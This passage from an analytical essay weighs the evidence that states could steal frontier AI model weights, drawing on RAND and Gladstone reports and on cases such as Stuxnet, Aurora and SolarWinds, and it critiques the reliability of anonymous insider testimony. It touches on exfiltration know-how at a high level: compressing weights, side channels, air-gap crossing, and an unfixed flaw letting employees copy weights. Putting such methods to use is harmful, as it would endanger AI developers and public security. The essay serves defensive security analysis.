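Natanz was in one way a harder target than an AI company, because its control systems had no internet connection, while a commercial model has to be online for its customers. But the attackers only had to get a small program in. They must have learned a good deal about the plant's equipment beforehand, probably by spying, but they did not need to copy terabytes of data out. The operation is therefore strong evidence that a determined state can reach an isolated machine, but only weak evidence that it can steal that much data from one.

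In June 2023 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, announced that it had found spyware on its employees' iPhones, in an attack it named Operation Triangulation. RAND took the case to show that exploitable flaws exist even in companies that make security a priority. The attackers used four zero-days, which suggests a well-funded group, but nobody had publicly established who they were when RAND wrote. Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed American intelligence and accused Apple of helping. Apple denied this, and Kaspersky did not name a culprit.

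The spyware sent back data such as microphone recordings and the phone's location. A spy who controlled an AI researcher's phone could learn a lot this way, perhaps including a password, and under RAND's definition that could count as a successful attack. But the weights would still be on a server, and the phone couldn't simply copy them. Triangulation therefore resembles an early step in stealing weights. Because it is uncertain who was behind it, it is also a poor example of what any particular state can do.

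Operation Aurora is a closer precedent, because the attackers copied secrets from technology companies, one of which now builds frontier AI. Google announced in January 2010 that it had lost some of its intellectual property in an attack from China. According to RAND, the campaign began with phishing messages aimed at specific employees and compromised the trade secrets of several leading American companies. According to Aschenbrenner's list, the attackers altered Google's source code, but the headline of the Wired article that RAND cites says only that they had the ability to do so.

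Google's account and later technical analysis indicate that the attack probably came from China. The government's role is harder to establish, and China denied involvement. The most direct public evidence is a leaked American diplomatic cable about a Chinese contact who told the US embassy that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had directed the attack. The contact's claim is hearsay, though there is rarely court-quality evidence of who ordered an intelligence operation.

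Source code and weights are both valuable files on a company's servers, so Aurora is a fair comparison for the early stages of a theft. But source code is much smaller, and programmers have to read and change it every day. Hardly anyone needs to read a whole weights file, so a company can guard it more tightly. Google also rebuilt its internal access controls after the attack, so the 2009 breach is weak evidence about its defences in 2024.

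In the remaining case, the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model, the companies did lose control of weights, but this case is the least like state espionage. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that Meta was giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to publish it anyway. As he understood it, one person who had the weights put them online. Mistral had also been relaxed about its model and had distributed a version of it to clients. Its chief executive said an "overenthusiastic employee" of one client had uploaded the file anonymously to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where he jokingly suggested that the uploader consider crediting the company.

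The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are the only two cases involving model weights that RAND cites, and neither involved a state or a break-in. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked LLaMA, and the account of the Mistral leak comes from the company. The files were also fairly small. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, a small fraction of the estimates of GPT-4's size. The leaks show that a company can't recall weights once they are public. Nevo said these leaks were not what he was worried about or what his report was about.

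### Two closer comparisons

Nevo gave 80,000 Hours a better example of patient copying. Hackers whom he linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and hid a backdoor in its software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The hackers chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Pentagon, and ran each of those intrusions by hand. Investigators later estimated that the hackers had gone undetected for about 14 months. The US government formally blamed the Russian service in 2021, so the attribution is firmer than for Aurora or Triangulation.

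A thief after weights would also want to enter through a supplier, stay unnoticed and copy files for months. But Nevo said that the public does not fully know what the hackers copied, and warned that reaching some Pentagon documents did not mean reaching all of them. The hackers could also choose the most useful of 18,000 victims, while someone who wants one company's weights has to get into that company, even if it doesn't use the compromised software.

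The example in RAND's appendix that comes closest in size is an accident. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data to the public, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token for its cloud service gave wider permissions than intended. RAND did not report that an attacker had copied the data. The accident shows that a large technology company can accidentally leave terabytes unprotected, but not that a spy can remove terabytes from a system whose owner is watching for that.

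### Where the figures on state hacking came from

Single cases can't convey how much states invest in hacking, so RAND added four figures. They come from quite different kinds of source.

| Figure | Origin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 231 US cyber operations in 2011 | A secret budget leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) | Counts operations to disrupt or manipulate, not to copy |
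| $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020 | A March 2019 article about a budget request | A request is not yet spending, and the category includes defence |
| More than 175,000 hackers in China | A ratio given by the FBI's director | He gave no headcount |
| $400 million to $800 million for North Korean cyber operations | A defector's account, reported by the BBC in 2015 | One person's estimate, nine years old by 2024 |

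The count of 231 operations has the best source, since it comes from the government's own classified documents. But Gellman and Nakashima explained that US agencies use the term "offensive cyber-operations" for activities meant to manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or computers. The definition they quoted comes from a presidential directive of 2012, a year after the count. American doctrine treats secretly entering a system to copy data as a separate category, called "exploitation". Under that definition, the 231 would not include stealing a company's weights.

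The same article's figures on exploitation are more relevant. A $652 million programme called GENIE placed hidden software, or implants, in foreign computers and network equipment. In 2011 it had active implants in 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448 of them, about 12%, because human operators had to control them. By 2013 the NSA had brought online an automated system that could potentially manage millions of implants. Putting an implant in a router is not the same as stealing guarded files, but the figures suggest that a leading agency could get into more systems than its staff had time to exploit.

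RAND's figure for China takes some reconstructing. On 27 April 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, asked a House committee for more money to fight cyber threats. Warminsky, in *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*, quotes him as saying that Chinese hackers would outnumber FBI cyber personnel by that ratio even if all of the bureau's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China. To get from there to 175,000, one has to assume that the FBI had 3,500 cyber staff:

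50 × 3,500 = 175,000

RAND cited only Wray's statement and did not show this step. The assumption that the FBI had 3,500 cyber staff is not absurd. In a transcript of the hearing from the transcription company Rev (2023), a lawmaker says that 11,000 positions would be a third of the FBI's workforce. That implies about 33,000 employees, so cyber staff would be a little over a tenth of them. But if the FBI had 2,000 cyber staff, the same ratio would give 100,000 hackers. Wray also did not define a hacker. The total might include contractors and criminals as well as government staff, and he told the committee that it was getting harder to tell where the state threat ended and the criminal one began.

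Wray had a reason to choose a striking comparison, since the FBI was asking for 192 more cyber positions. The claim may still be true, and "at least" suggests he thought the ratio was conservative. However, 175,000 is an estimate based on an unstated number. RAND fairly says that Wray "implied" the figure, but a later writer could easily drop that word.

RAND wrote that the US Defense Department "allocated" at least $3.7 billion in 2020, but the article it cites appeared in March 2019 and was about a request to Congress. Cyber operations budgets also cover defence, which received about a third of the $1.02 billion total in the NSA-led programme that Gellman and Nakashima described. The North Korean range, which RAND marked as an allegation, comes from a defector who said that the regime spent 10 to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations. Together, the range and those percentages imply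 a military budget of about $4 billion.

The four figures, if right, make it believable that some states can put hundreds of people on one operation, which RAND needed for its definitions of OC4 and OC5. But they measure effort, not how often such operations succeed against a company that is expecting them.

### Can a state run 100 OC4 operations a year?

RAND says the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company that could stop nine out of ten would still be vulnerable to a state that kept trying.

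RAND gave no source for the number. The leaked count of 231 operations doesn't support it, because that count covers a different kind of activity. Gellman and Nakashima wrote that the budget document gave few other details, though it did classify nearly three-quarters of the operations as aimed at top-priority targets. That doesn't show where they fall in RAND's scheme, because an agency can run a small, cheap operation against an important target.

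One can at least check whether the claim is affordable. At the top of its range, an OC4 operation uses 100 people for a year and costs $10 million, so 100 of them would need 10,000 people and $1 billion a year. GENIE had a staff of 1,870 and $652 million. It could have paid for about 65 operations of that size but staffed only about 19. (The budget is for 2013 and the staff figure appears to be for 2011, so this is a rough comparison.)

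However, the definition gives the maximum size of an OC4 operation, and most are presumably smaller. OC3 covers operations with up to ten outside professionals and $1 million. If operations just above those limits count as OC4, GENIE had enough staff to run nearly 190 at a time. The CIA and the military also had their own programmes, and operations share tools and infrastructure, which makes each one cheaper.

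The claim is therefore plausible for the United States if OC4 includes fairly small operations, but doubtful for GENIE alone if OC4 means operations near the ceiling. For China and Russia, the claim is an inference. US intelligence regarded them as the most formidable cyber threats, with Iran a distant third, according to Gellman and Nakashima, but RAND cited no count of their operations comparable to the American one. The number is probably an informed judgment about capacity, most likely from RAND's interviews, and it covers operations that states can launch, whether or not they succeed.

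### What a list of successes leaves out

A list of successful attacks doesn't show how many attempts were made. Ten famous breaches could be the result of 12 attempts or 12,000, which would imply very different chances of success. RAND's appendix can't be used to estimate that chance, because RAND looked for successes when deciding which attack vectors to include. Nevo acknowledged that there must be some failures, but gave no examples. Even a government would find it hard to count attempts, since a defender may never notice the failures and an attacker has no reason to publish them.

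Each success therefore proves that an attack on that target worked once, which is enough to show that good security doesn't always stop a state. We can't tell from it whether a state's chance against a particular AI company is 5% or 95%, and those two numbers would justify very different amounts of spending.

The public list of attacks may omit successes as well as failures. RAND reported that many of its national security experts said the public never learned of most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about. Readers therefore can't tell from the list alone whether it makes attackers look too strong or too weak.

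When comparing past operations with weight theft, the attacker's task matters as much as the odds of success. A saboteur needs to get in and have an effect, and may not mind if the victim notices afterwards. A thief who copies weights over a network has to stay hidden until all the data has left, because a company that notices halfway can cut the connection. Stuxnet was sabotage, so it provides little evidence about copying data out undetected. Aurora and SolarWinds provide more, but neither is a documented case of someone removing a single file of several terabytes from a system designed to stop it.

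RAND's examples on isolated networks partly fill this gap. The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malicious tools, built over 15 years, that used USB devices to cross air gaps. It suspected states of using all 17. RAND added that data usually leaves isolated networks on USB drives too. One expert told RAND that classified American networks meant to be isolated made about 300 unintended outside connections a year. These examples suggest that isolation fails more often than people expect, but they don't show how much data an attacker could move before someone noticed. RAND also reported that many experts thought leaking full weights through side channels was infeasible because those channels carry so little data.

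File size also protects model weights less than it seemed to in 2024, because attackers can compress the weights before sending them out (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*).

Past operations can be useful evidence even if no single one matches a theft of weights in every respect. Stuxnet showed that a state can reach an isolated machine, Aurora that attackers can take a technology company's code, and SolarWinds that they can stay hidden for over a year. If states have managed each stage separately, they can probably combine them, and Stuxnet in particular shows that they can coordinate a long chain of steps. But a theft of weights has to pass every stage in the same operation without detection, so it is less likely to succeed than any one stage, and the final transfer is the stage with the least evidence behind it.

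RAND has a simpler reply, which is that a guide for defenders only has to show that an attack is possible. A company choosing its defenses needs to know which methods attackers have used, not how many attackers gave up. For an easy measure, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, one good example of an attacker exploiting a forgotten copy is reason enough. RAND's appendix has several, including Uber's loss of user data from a poorly secured backup. The reply is convincing for measures like these but weaker for more demanding ones, because a company or government deciding whether to spend years on SL5 has to weigh that effort against the probability of an attack that only SL5 would stop.

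### Do states want the weights?

A state that could steal weights might still prefer to steal something else. RAND's feasibility scores don't show which it would prefer, because they are based on the assumption that the attacker wants weights. The definition covers whether the attacker would be willing to use a method "when necessary to steal model weights", so an expert could have given bribery a 5 at OC5 while believing that no state was yet interested in weights.

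The four cases are better evidence of intent than the scores are, but none involved a state trying to steal AI secrets. Aurora is the most useful because somebody in China wanted an American technology company's intellectual property, and if the leaked cable is right, the country's leaders ordered the attack. The motives were mixed, though, as Google said a primary goal was to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Stuxnet shows that states will spend years on a target when they think their security depends on it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks provide no evidence of what states want, and after them anybody could download the files.

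US officials have also described a broader pattern of Chinese commercial espionage. Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1* reports that Wray told the committee China had stolen more American personal and corporate data than all other nations combined. Ten years earlier, US officials had told Gellman and Nakashima that American and Chinese hacking tools differed little, and that the main difference was that China stole corporate secrets for financial gain. These officials worked for a rival government, but Aurora fits the pattern they described. A country that steals trade secrets from American technology companies would have an obvious reason to want the weights of their best models.

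According to the same article, US intelligence had come to believe that some hackers employed by the Chinese military went back to work at night to steal defence industry secrets and sell them for their own profit. Government hackers therefore don't always steal on the government's orders, and the pattern of what they steal doesn't show how highly the leadership ranks any one secret.

That ranking matters because even rich intelligence agencies have to choose among targets. The American budget documents named Iran, North Korea, China and Russia as the hardest targets and gave special attention to finding suspected terrorists. A similar Chinese or Russian list with AI companies near the top would be strong evidence that those states intend to steal model weights. RAND cited no such list, and even Aschenbrenner doubted that China's leaders ranked AI so highly yet.

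How much intent a theft requires also depends on the size of the operation. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that Russia and China have many groups with assignments such as stealing commercial secrets, for whom it is "not that terrible if they get caught". A group like that might try to steal weights simply because they are valuable, without a special decision by senior leaders. The general record of espionage makes such attempts quite likely, even in 2024. But an OC5 operation could occupy 1,000 people for years, and a government would have to want the weights about as badly as the makers of Stuxnet wanted to stop Iran's centrifuges.

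## What did Gladstone's claims about weak security rest on?

Gladstone said it had information from inside AI companies about how well they guarded their weights in 2024, which past operations cannot show. Its team talked to people at several of the companies and reported that many technical staff thought their employers could not keep out a capable spy. Gladstone did not name these people or say how many there were. Their testimony is fair evidence that some employees were worried about security, but weaker evidence of how common the worry was, and weaker still of whether a state had stolen anything.

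### Thirteen months of conversations

According to one sentence in the executive summary, Harris and colleagues worked for thirteen months and spoke with more than 200 people. These included officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, people at major cloud providers and AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier AI companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic among these companies.

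The figure of 200 covers the whole project, which also dealt with chip exports, legal liability, treaties and the danger of losing control of AI. The summary doesn't show how many of the 200 worked at AI companies or how many of those discussed security, and it doesn't list the interview questions. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Gladstone interviewed people about what risks "keep them up at night". The phrase may be the journalist's, but if interviewers did ask something like it, they would have collected worries even from people who thought their company's security was good on the whole.

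Early reactions mostly concerned the proposals rather than the evidence. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the report's concrete detail and diagrams, based on a skim of the full text. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed ban on very large training runs.

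Zvi Mowshowitz examined the evidence more closely in *On the Gladstone Report*. He had to request the full report, which he then went through section by section. He mostly believed Gladstone's picture, but he had believed something similar beforehand, and he thought the report would not convince an informed sceptic. He called its accounts of companies unprepared for losing control of their AI "anecdata" because they came from three people out of about 200, and a sceptic could assume these were the three most worried. He asked what percentage of the people interviewed thought their company was unprepared. Someone replying for Gladstone thanked him and corrected his reading of the report's computing thresholds, but gave no percentages. Mowshowitz's question was about loss of control rather than theft, but it also applies to the claims about security.

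Gladstone's "informal contacts" went back to at least 2020. Harris and Harris (2025) recalled in their follow-up report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, that a technical background and talks with "the right friends at OpenAI" had been enough to draw them into AI and national security that year. People tell friends things they would never tell an official interviewer. Gladstone may have learned a good deal this way that no company would have confirmed, but a group of friends is not a representative sample of the workforce.

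The summary's one sentence on theft, about AI systems being stolen and turned against American interests, has a single reference, to a section called "Notable players, their products and capabilities" in a 2023 survey. The same three authors wrote that survey as an earlier deliverable to the State Department. Contractors often build on their own earlier work, and the survey may have cited outside evidence. But the theft claim is the only referenced claim in the summary supported solely by Gladstone's own work, as the others all have at least one outside source, such as an interview with a company's chief executive.

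### "Many of their own technical staff"

The main evidence was in the full report, in a sentence that Perrigo quoted. By the "private judgment of many of their own technical staff", Harris and colleagues wrote, security at many frontier AI companies was "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker". (IP is intellectual property.)

That sentence uses "many" for both the staff and the companies, and neither number is clear. The summary gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of frontier companies, and Mowshowitz took the term to mean only those three, so "many" companies could be two or three. "Technical staff" could mean security engineers, people who run the computing clusters, or researchers who design models and have never worked in security. The excerpts that Gladstone shared with Perrigo named neither the people nor their companies.

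The meaning also depends on who counts as a sophisticated attacker. If the staff meant an OC5 operation by a leading state, which RAND thought nobody could yet defend against, they were probably right about every company in the world, so their judgment would show little about whether AI companies were careless. If they meant a criminal gang, their judgment would mean the companies were failing badly. The wording suggests something in between, such as a routine state operation.

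In the next sentence, Harris and colleagues gave their own, stronger view. They thought attempts to take the models themselves were "likely to succeed", "if they have not already", unless the government helped directly to prevent them. The staff had judged only the protection of intellectual property in general, which includes ideas that an employee can carry out in their head. Harris and colleagues also gave no evidence for their suggestion that models may already have been stolen.

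For an allegation that one company was gaming its safety tests, Gladstone's report cited an expert with "direct knowledge" of that company's practices. Readers can therefore see how the expert knew, even without a name. The sentence about security has no such description of a source.

### How one conversation reached a newspaper

In June 2024 the Harris brothers gave some examples to a newspaper, The Washington Times (2024). In one of them, a security official at an AI company said the company wasn't concerned about Chinese theft, because it had seen no models from China that resembled its own work. Gladstone offered this as a sign of how little AI companies understood espionage. The story had passed through several people by the time it appeared in print:

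1. The security official spoke to an AI worker. The official may have given one reason out of several, or a short answer to a colleague who had no need to know how the company watches for intruders.
2. An insider told Gladstone. If the insider was not the AI worker, somebody must also have told the insider. Anyone in this chain could have remembered the alarming part and forgotten the qualifications.
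3. The Harris brothers told the newspaper. They picked this story out of everything they had heard, presumably because it was striking, and told it in their own words.
4. The newspaper published it, below a sentence stating that security professionals "do not seem to fully understand" the threat. One official had become a profession.

The story varies even within the article. In Edouard Harris's version, the official had seen no Chinese models that resembled the company's. In Jeremie Harris's, the official had seen no Chinese results of the same quality on public leaderboards, which rank models by performance. These are different arguments, because a thief could disguise a stolen model and still score well with it. Jeremie's version is in quotation marks, but it starts with "The idea is", so it is his paraphrase of the official.

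If the official did reason this way, the reasoning was poor, because a spy agency has no need to publish what it steals. But the story is at most evidence of how one person at one company thought. The company could still have restricted access to its weights very tightly.

Jeremie Harris's other example was staff taking their laptops to "the nearest Starbucks" to work. This claim is easier to believe, because anyone in the café could have seen it. The newspaper said such habits are not outlandish in the American tech sector, but thought them a bigger problem for people working with powerful models. How big a problem depends on what the laptops could access, which Harris didn't say. He also didn't say which company he meant or how many people did this.

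Edouard Harris made the article's largest claim in response to the argument that companies can't spare time for security because China would catch up. He said America had no lead to protect, since its work was "just being stolen on a routine basis". The article contains no case, source or number to support this. Harris called what was being stolen "stuff", which could mean weights, code or ideas.

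Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously and that safety had always been a core element of its work. The statement doesn't address any particular practice, but Gladstone had refused to say which company did what, so Google DeepMind had little to deny. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. Another anonymous source, close to House lawmakers who had met Google DeepMind in 2023, told the newspaper that the company's researchers seemed more focused on security than academics were.

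The State Department repeated its disclaimer to the newspaper and called Gladstone's work "just one of many sources" it might consult. The article nonetheless opens by attributing the findings to "U.S. government-backed researchers". The government paid for the first report, but readers could easily take the phrase to mean officials had checked what Gladstone heard.

### Six tests for anonymous testimony

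Readers can't question an anonymous witness, but they can ask what kind of witness it is and how the investigators found them.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| First-hand knowledge | Did the witness see it, or hear about it? |
| Competence | Could the witness judge what they saw? |
| Independence | Do several witnesses have separate knowledge, or are they repeating one story? |
| Selection | How did the investigators find the witnesses, and whom did they miss? |
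| Motive | What could the witness gain or lose by speaking? |
| Corroboration | Does anything besides the testimony support it? |

An AI researcher can know first-hand that a manager turned down a request for tighter security, or that any colleague could copy the weights. A researcher is much less likely to know that a foreign intelligence service has copied them, because a good spy leaves few traces, and the people who would find them work in the company's security team or the government. Gladstone's sources were therefore better placed to support the claim that security was weak than the claim that thefts had occurred. One researcher told the brothers of a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because "probably" everything it did was being spied on. The word "probably" suggests that staff suspected spying but did not know of a theft.

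The competence of Gladstone's sources is harder to assess without their job titles. Jeremie Harris said in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* that his team used to relay reports from "frontier AI safety researchers" to policymakers. These researchers know a great deal about how models behave, but may know little about how their company's network is divided up or what an intelligence service can do to it. Judging whether a company could resist a sophisticated attacker requires understanding both the company and the attacker, as a senior security engineer might. If several of Gladstone's sources had that job, the claim would be much stronger than it looks.

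The sources may also have been repeating one another. Harris and Harris wrote that they had spent four years working with a network of insiders, and that the "Silicon Valley gossip mill" was surprisingly reliable for anyone who knew the right people. But if ten people in the same circle have heard about the same security lapse, their ten accounts are little better evidence than one. Gladstone may have traced its stories to separate origins, but it published nothing to show that it had.

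Selection bias is the most serious problem. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that Gladstone had served as "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. Suppose 25 of a company's 500 technical staff think its security is poor, and 20 of them talk to Gladstone, along with five of the other 475. Then 80% of the people Gladstone hears from think security is poor, and Gladstone could truthfully write that many staff are worried, although only 5% of the staff hold that view.

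Harris replied that the people who follow the risks most closely, and often know the most about them, tend to be the most concerned. Four worried security engineers should count for more than 400 unworried colleagues who have never thought about the subject. But this argument is weaker if the worried people specialized in some other danger of AI, as many in Gladstone's network seem to have done.

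Some sources wanted particular policies. During a tour of one company, a researcher quietly took Jeremie Harris aside, urged him to be more ambitious and asked him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research. Somebody who wants that has a reason to describe the company's security in dark terms. He was also taking a risk for no obvious personal gain, which suggests that he was sincere, though sincere people exaggerate as well. (Gladstone, which briefed officials on AI for a living, had interests of its own.)

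The best corroboration comes from the brothers' own experience. As early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with no official role, they were receiving updates on companies' secret training runs. This is good evidence that staff at AI companies leaked secrets in conversation, but model weights can't leak that way.

One part of the key sentence is still well supported. Gladstone reported employees' private judgment, and employees are the best authorities on what they think. Unless Gladstone invented or badly distorted its interviews, some technical staff at some leading companies believed in early 2024 that their employers could not stop a determined spy.

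### Why the sources stayed anonymous

The sources had good reasons not to give their names. Technology companies often make employees sign confidentiality agreements, and an employee who publicly described a security flaw could be fired and sued. Harris told Perrigo that many of the people he spoke to expected to lose any influence over later decisions at their companies if they blew the whistle. One former researcher told the brothers that companies were trying to "crack down" on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

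Withholding details can also be responsible. Publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it helps attackers. Even a job title can expose a source, because the industry has only a handful of leading companies and a manager might guess who "a security engineer at Anthropic" was. If Gladstone had insisted on names, it would probably have heard less, and mostly from people who had nothing bad to report.

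But Gladstone could have published numbers without exposing its sources. For example, it could have written that it asked 30 employees at three companies about security, that 18 thought it was inadequate against a state, and that six of those 18 worked in security. Nobody could identify a person from those numbers. RAND published the size of each group of experts while keeping some of their names secret.

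Gladstone itself did something similar in 2025, on another subject. When Harris and Harris reported how likely researchers thought people were to lose control of a superintelligent AI, they explained in a footnote that the assessment came from discussions with 12 current or former researchers at frontier companies. In the same footnote, they compared researchers who had a financial interest in those companies with those who did not, and reported no noticeable difference. They gave nothing comparable for their claims about theft.

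### The 2025 follow-up

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, examined how the US government could run a secure national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The brothers spent 12 months on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Their sources now included former special forces soldiers and former operatives who had run hacking campaigns for states. These people could judge what an attacker can do, which many AI researchers can't.

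The section on the scope of the investigation explains which questions about a national project the brothers set out to answer, but not how they chose their interviewees, what they asked or how they checked the answers. It describes their method hardly better than the single sentence in the 2024 summary does. Elsewhere they attribute claims to "several researchers" or "dozens of sources".

Some of the evidence is stronger than hearsay. In November 2024 the brothers inspected a working data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence professionals, looking for weaknesses and questioning its head of security. The team concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. But this finding is about sabotage, and an attacker who can disable a data centre can't necessarily copy the files inside it.

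Outsiders can't check the finding either, because the brothers blacked out the details and randomised the length of the gaps. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo reports that the brothers told TIME an unredacted copy had circulated in the White House. A few officials may therefore have been able to judge the evidence.

The redactions matter more where Gladstone disagreed with other specialists. Harris and Harris thought it plausible that some hostile states could, under certain conditions, copy weights through side channels, which many of RAND's experts had thought infeasible. But the brothers redacted most of their reasons. The only evidence they could share was a live demonstration in which someone reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of its hardware. An architecture contains far less information than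 the weights, so the demonstration doesn't settle the disagreement.

The strongest testimony about weak security came from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two flaws. One let users do things they should not have been able to do, such as grant access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other, by his assessment, would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected. An internal team of testers had found this flaw and recorded it in company documents and Slack messages. He said that security staff and management knew of both flaws but didn't fix them for months. He didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since.

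This account does much better on the six tests than anything Gladstone published in 2024. It concerns a named company and particular flaws, and if it is true, there should be written records that an auditor or a court could request. If both flaws existed together, a single dishonest employee could have taken the weights, so the company would have failed against OC3, a level well below a state's best efforts. But the account has no dates and comes from one person, who learned of the second flaw from others. OpenAI told Perrigo that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect its current practices, which does not rule out that the flaws had existed.

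Harris and Harris also conceded that most American frontier companies had improved their security somewhat since the 2024 report, but still judged it inadequate against states. The concession makes them more credible because it slightly weakens their own case. They also printed an objection to their claim that company executives underestimated foreign espionage. Another former OpenAI researcher said that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and didn't care, though he added that this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Both reports would have been much easier to weigh if every quotation had come with a similar note on what the speaker knew directly.

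The follow-up contains more public cases than the 2024 summary did. The brothers listed them in a footnote to show that the insiders' concerns "were justified":

- Chinese hackers had sent targeted phishing emails to OpenAI employees.
- A former Google engineer had taken AI trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese firms.
- Hackers backed by the Chinese state had obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened customers' data in the cloud.

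Readers can look up these three cases, which is an improvement. They are good evidence that people working for China, or hoping to profit there, were interested in American technology companies and that some of them succeeded, but none of the cases is a theft of model weights.

Yet the brothers' claims about weights had grown stronger. In the passage Perrigo quoted in 2024, they wrote that attempts to take models would probably succeed, "if they have not already". Writing about the same first inquiry in 2025, they said that, according to insiders, leading models' weights were "being regularly stolen by nation-state actors". If insiders had told them this before February 2024, the earlier wording was oddly cautious. They may have been holding back to protect someone, or they may have described their sources' suspicions more boldly a year later. They didn't explain the change or describe any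 particular theft of weights.

The brothers did hear of other kinds of theft. A former senior intelligence official told them of non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached China and become widely available to university students there. The brothers also told Perrigo they had learned of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. Intelligence officials and data-centre operators are well placed to know about such thefts. But the brothers didn't name the company or give a date, and the stolen "intellectual property" may or may not have included weights.

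The boldest statement in the follow-up is that all America's frontier AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The nearest thing to a source for it is a former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence, who gave almost the same assessment in almost the same words. He added that legislators would demand tighter controls if they understood how far foreign nationals might have compromised the companies. Earlier in the report, a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, makes much the same remark about legislators. The two may be the same man, though a reader would naturally count them as separate sources.

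Harris and Harris concluded from this that everyone should assume China's government already knew every algorithmic secret of every American AI company and had passed them to its own leading firms. Their stated reason was that such secrets "clearly aren't hard for them to steal". In a footnote they name Huawei, Alibaba and several others as likely recipients, but say they had "no specific information" about which companies these were.

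## Does independent evidence confirm that AI companies' security was weak?

RAND's 2024 report could not settle whether Gladstone's insiders were right, because RAND did not audit any AI company or publish a score for one. RAND wrote that frontier companies had not fully implemented its urgent measures, but did not say which companies lacked which ones. It also wrote that many organisations, including AI developers, already had many of the more basic protections, which could be true of the same companies.

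Other evidence comes from a named former OpenAI employee, an intrusion at OpenAI, the companies' security policies, and outside studies from 2025 and 2026. It shows fairly clearly that frontier companies could not have counted on stopping a determined effort by a leading state, but it gives much less support to the claim that they were careless by ordinary standards.

### Two meanings of "weak"

A company's security can be called weak because it falls below ordinary good practice, for example by not checking new employees' backgrounds or by letting too many people open sensitive files, or because a leading state could get past it if it tried hard enough. A well-run bank follows good practice, but a leading state could probably still break into it.

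A careless company can fix most of its security failings itself, but to stop a leading state's best efforts it would need the missing technology and government help that RAND described. Aschenbrenner accused the companies of carelessness when he wrote that they could barely keep out amateurs. The anonymous AI company staff in Gladstone's report doubted that their employers could resist a "sophisticated attacker", but they may only have meant that the companies couldn't stop a state.

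There is also a large middle ground between the two. A company might follow ordinary good practice and still lose its weights to a criminal gang or a trusted employee, which RAND classes as OC3 attackers. Many well-run companies would be in this position, since industry best practice reaches only about SL2. According to some of the best evidence about AI companies, they are in this position too.

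### Aschenbrenner's testimony

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the spring of 2024, so he could see how at least one frontier company handled its secrets. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that thousands of people at the AI companies had access to the most important training methods, with "basically no background-checking" and hardly any internal barriers. He also wrote that companies kept material on easily hacked online services, employees talked about their work at parties, and outsiders could learn things by looking through office windows.

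If he was right, the AI companies' security fell below ordinary good practice. He contrasted them with quantitative trading firms, which use secret mathematical methods to bet on markets. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation could give away such a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. The comparison is a good one because AI training methods can leak in the same way, and the trading firms keep their methods secret without government protection.

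However, Aschenbrenner wrote about AI companies in general, though his inside knowledge was of OpenAI. His most specific complaints were about training methods rather than weights. He wrote that the companies were "miles away" from sufficient security for weights, but his main evidence was a public document from Google DeepMind, not something he had seen at work. The former OpenAI researcher whom Gladstone quoted in 2025 gave more specific testimony about the weights.

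Aschenbrenner also argued that companies could not stop a leading state. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights of a human-level AI, if that were its top priority, even after a crash security programme by the companies. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This is one person's estimate, reported second-hand, but it fits what RAND wrote about SL5. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about everyday commercial espionage, which he thought private companies could probably learn to resist.

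He had raised the problem inside OpenAI before he published anything. Fortune (2024) reports that he sent the board a memo expressing concern that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. The company told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to the dismissal, and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

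The memo makes Aschenbrenner a more credible witness because he made this complaint while he still worked at OpenAI and had something to lose, before his dismissal gave him a reason to criticise the company. The board should also have a copy, so an investigator could check whether he exaggerated later. But the memo can only show what he believed at the time, and outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's general denial which of his descriptions were wrong.

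### The intrusion at OpenAI

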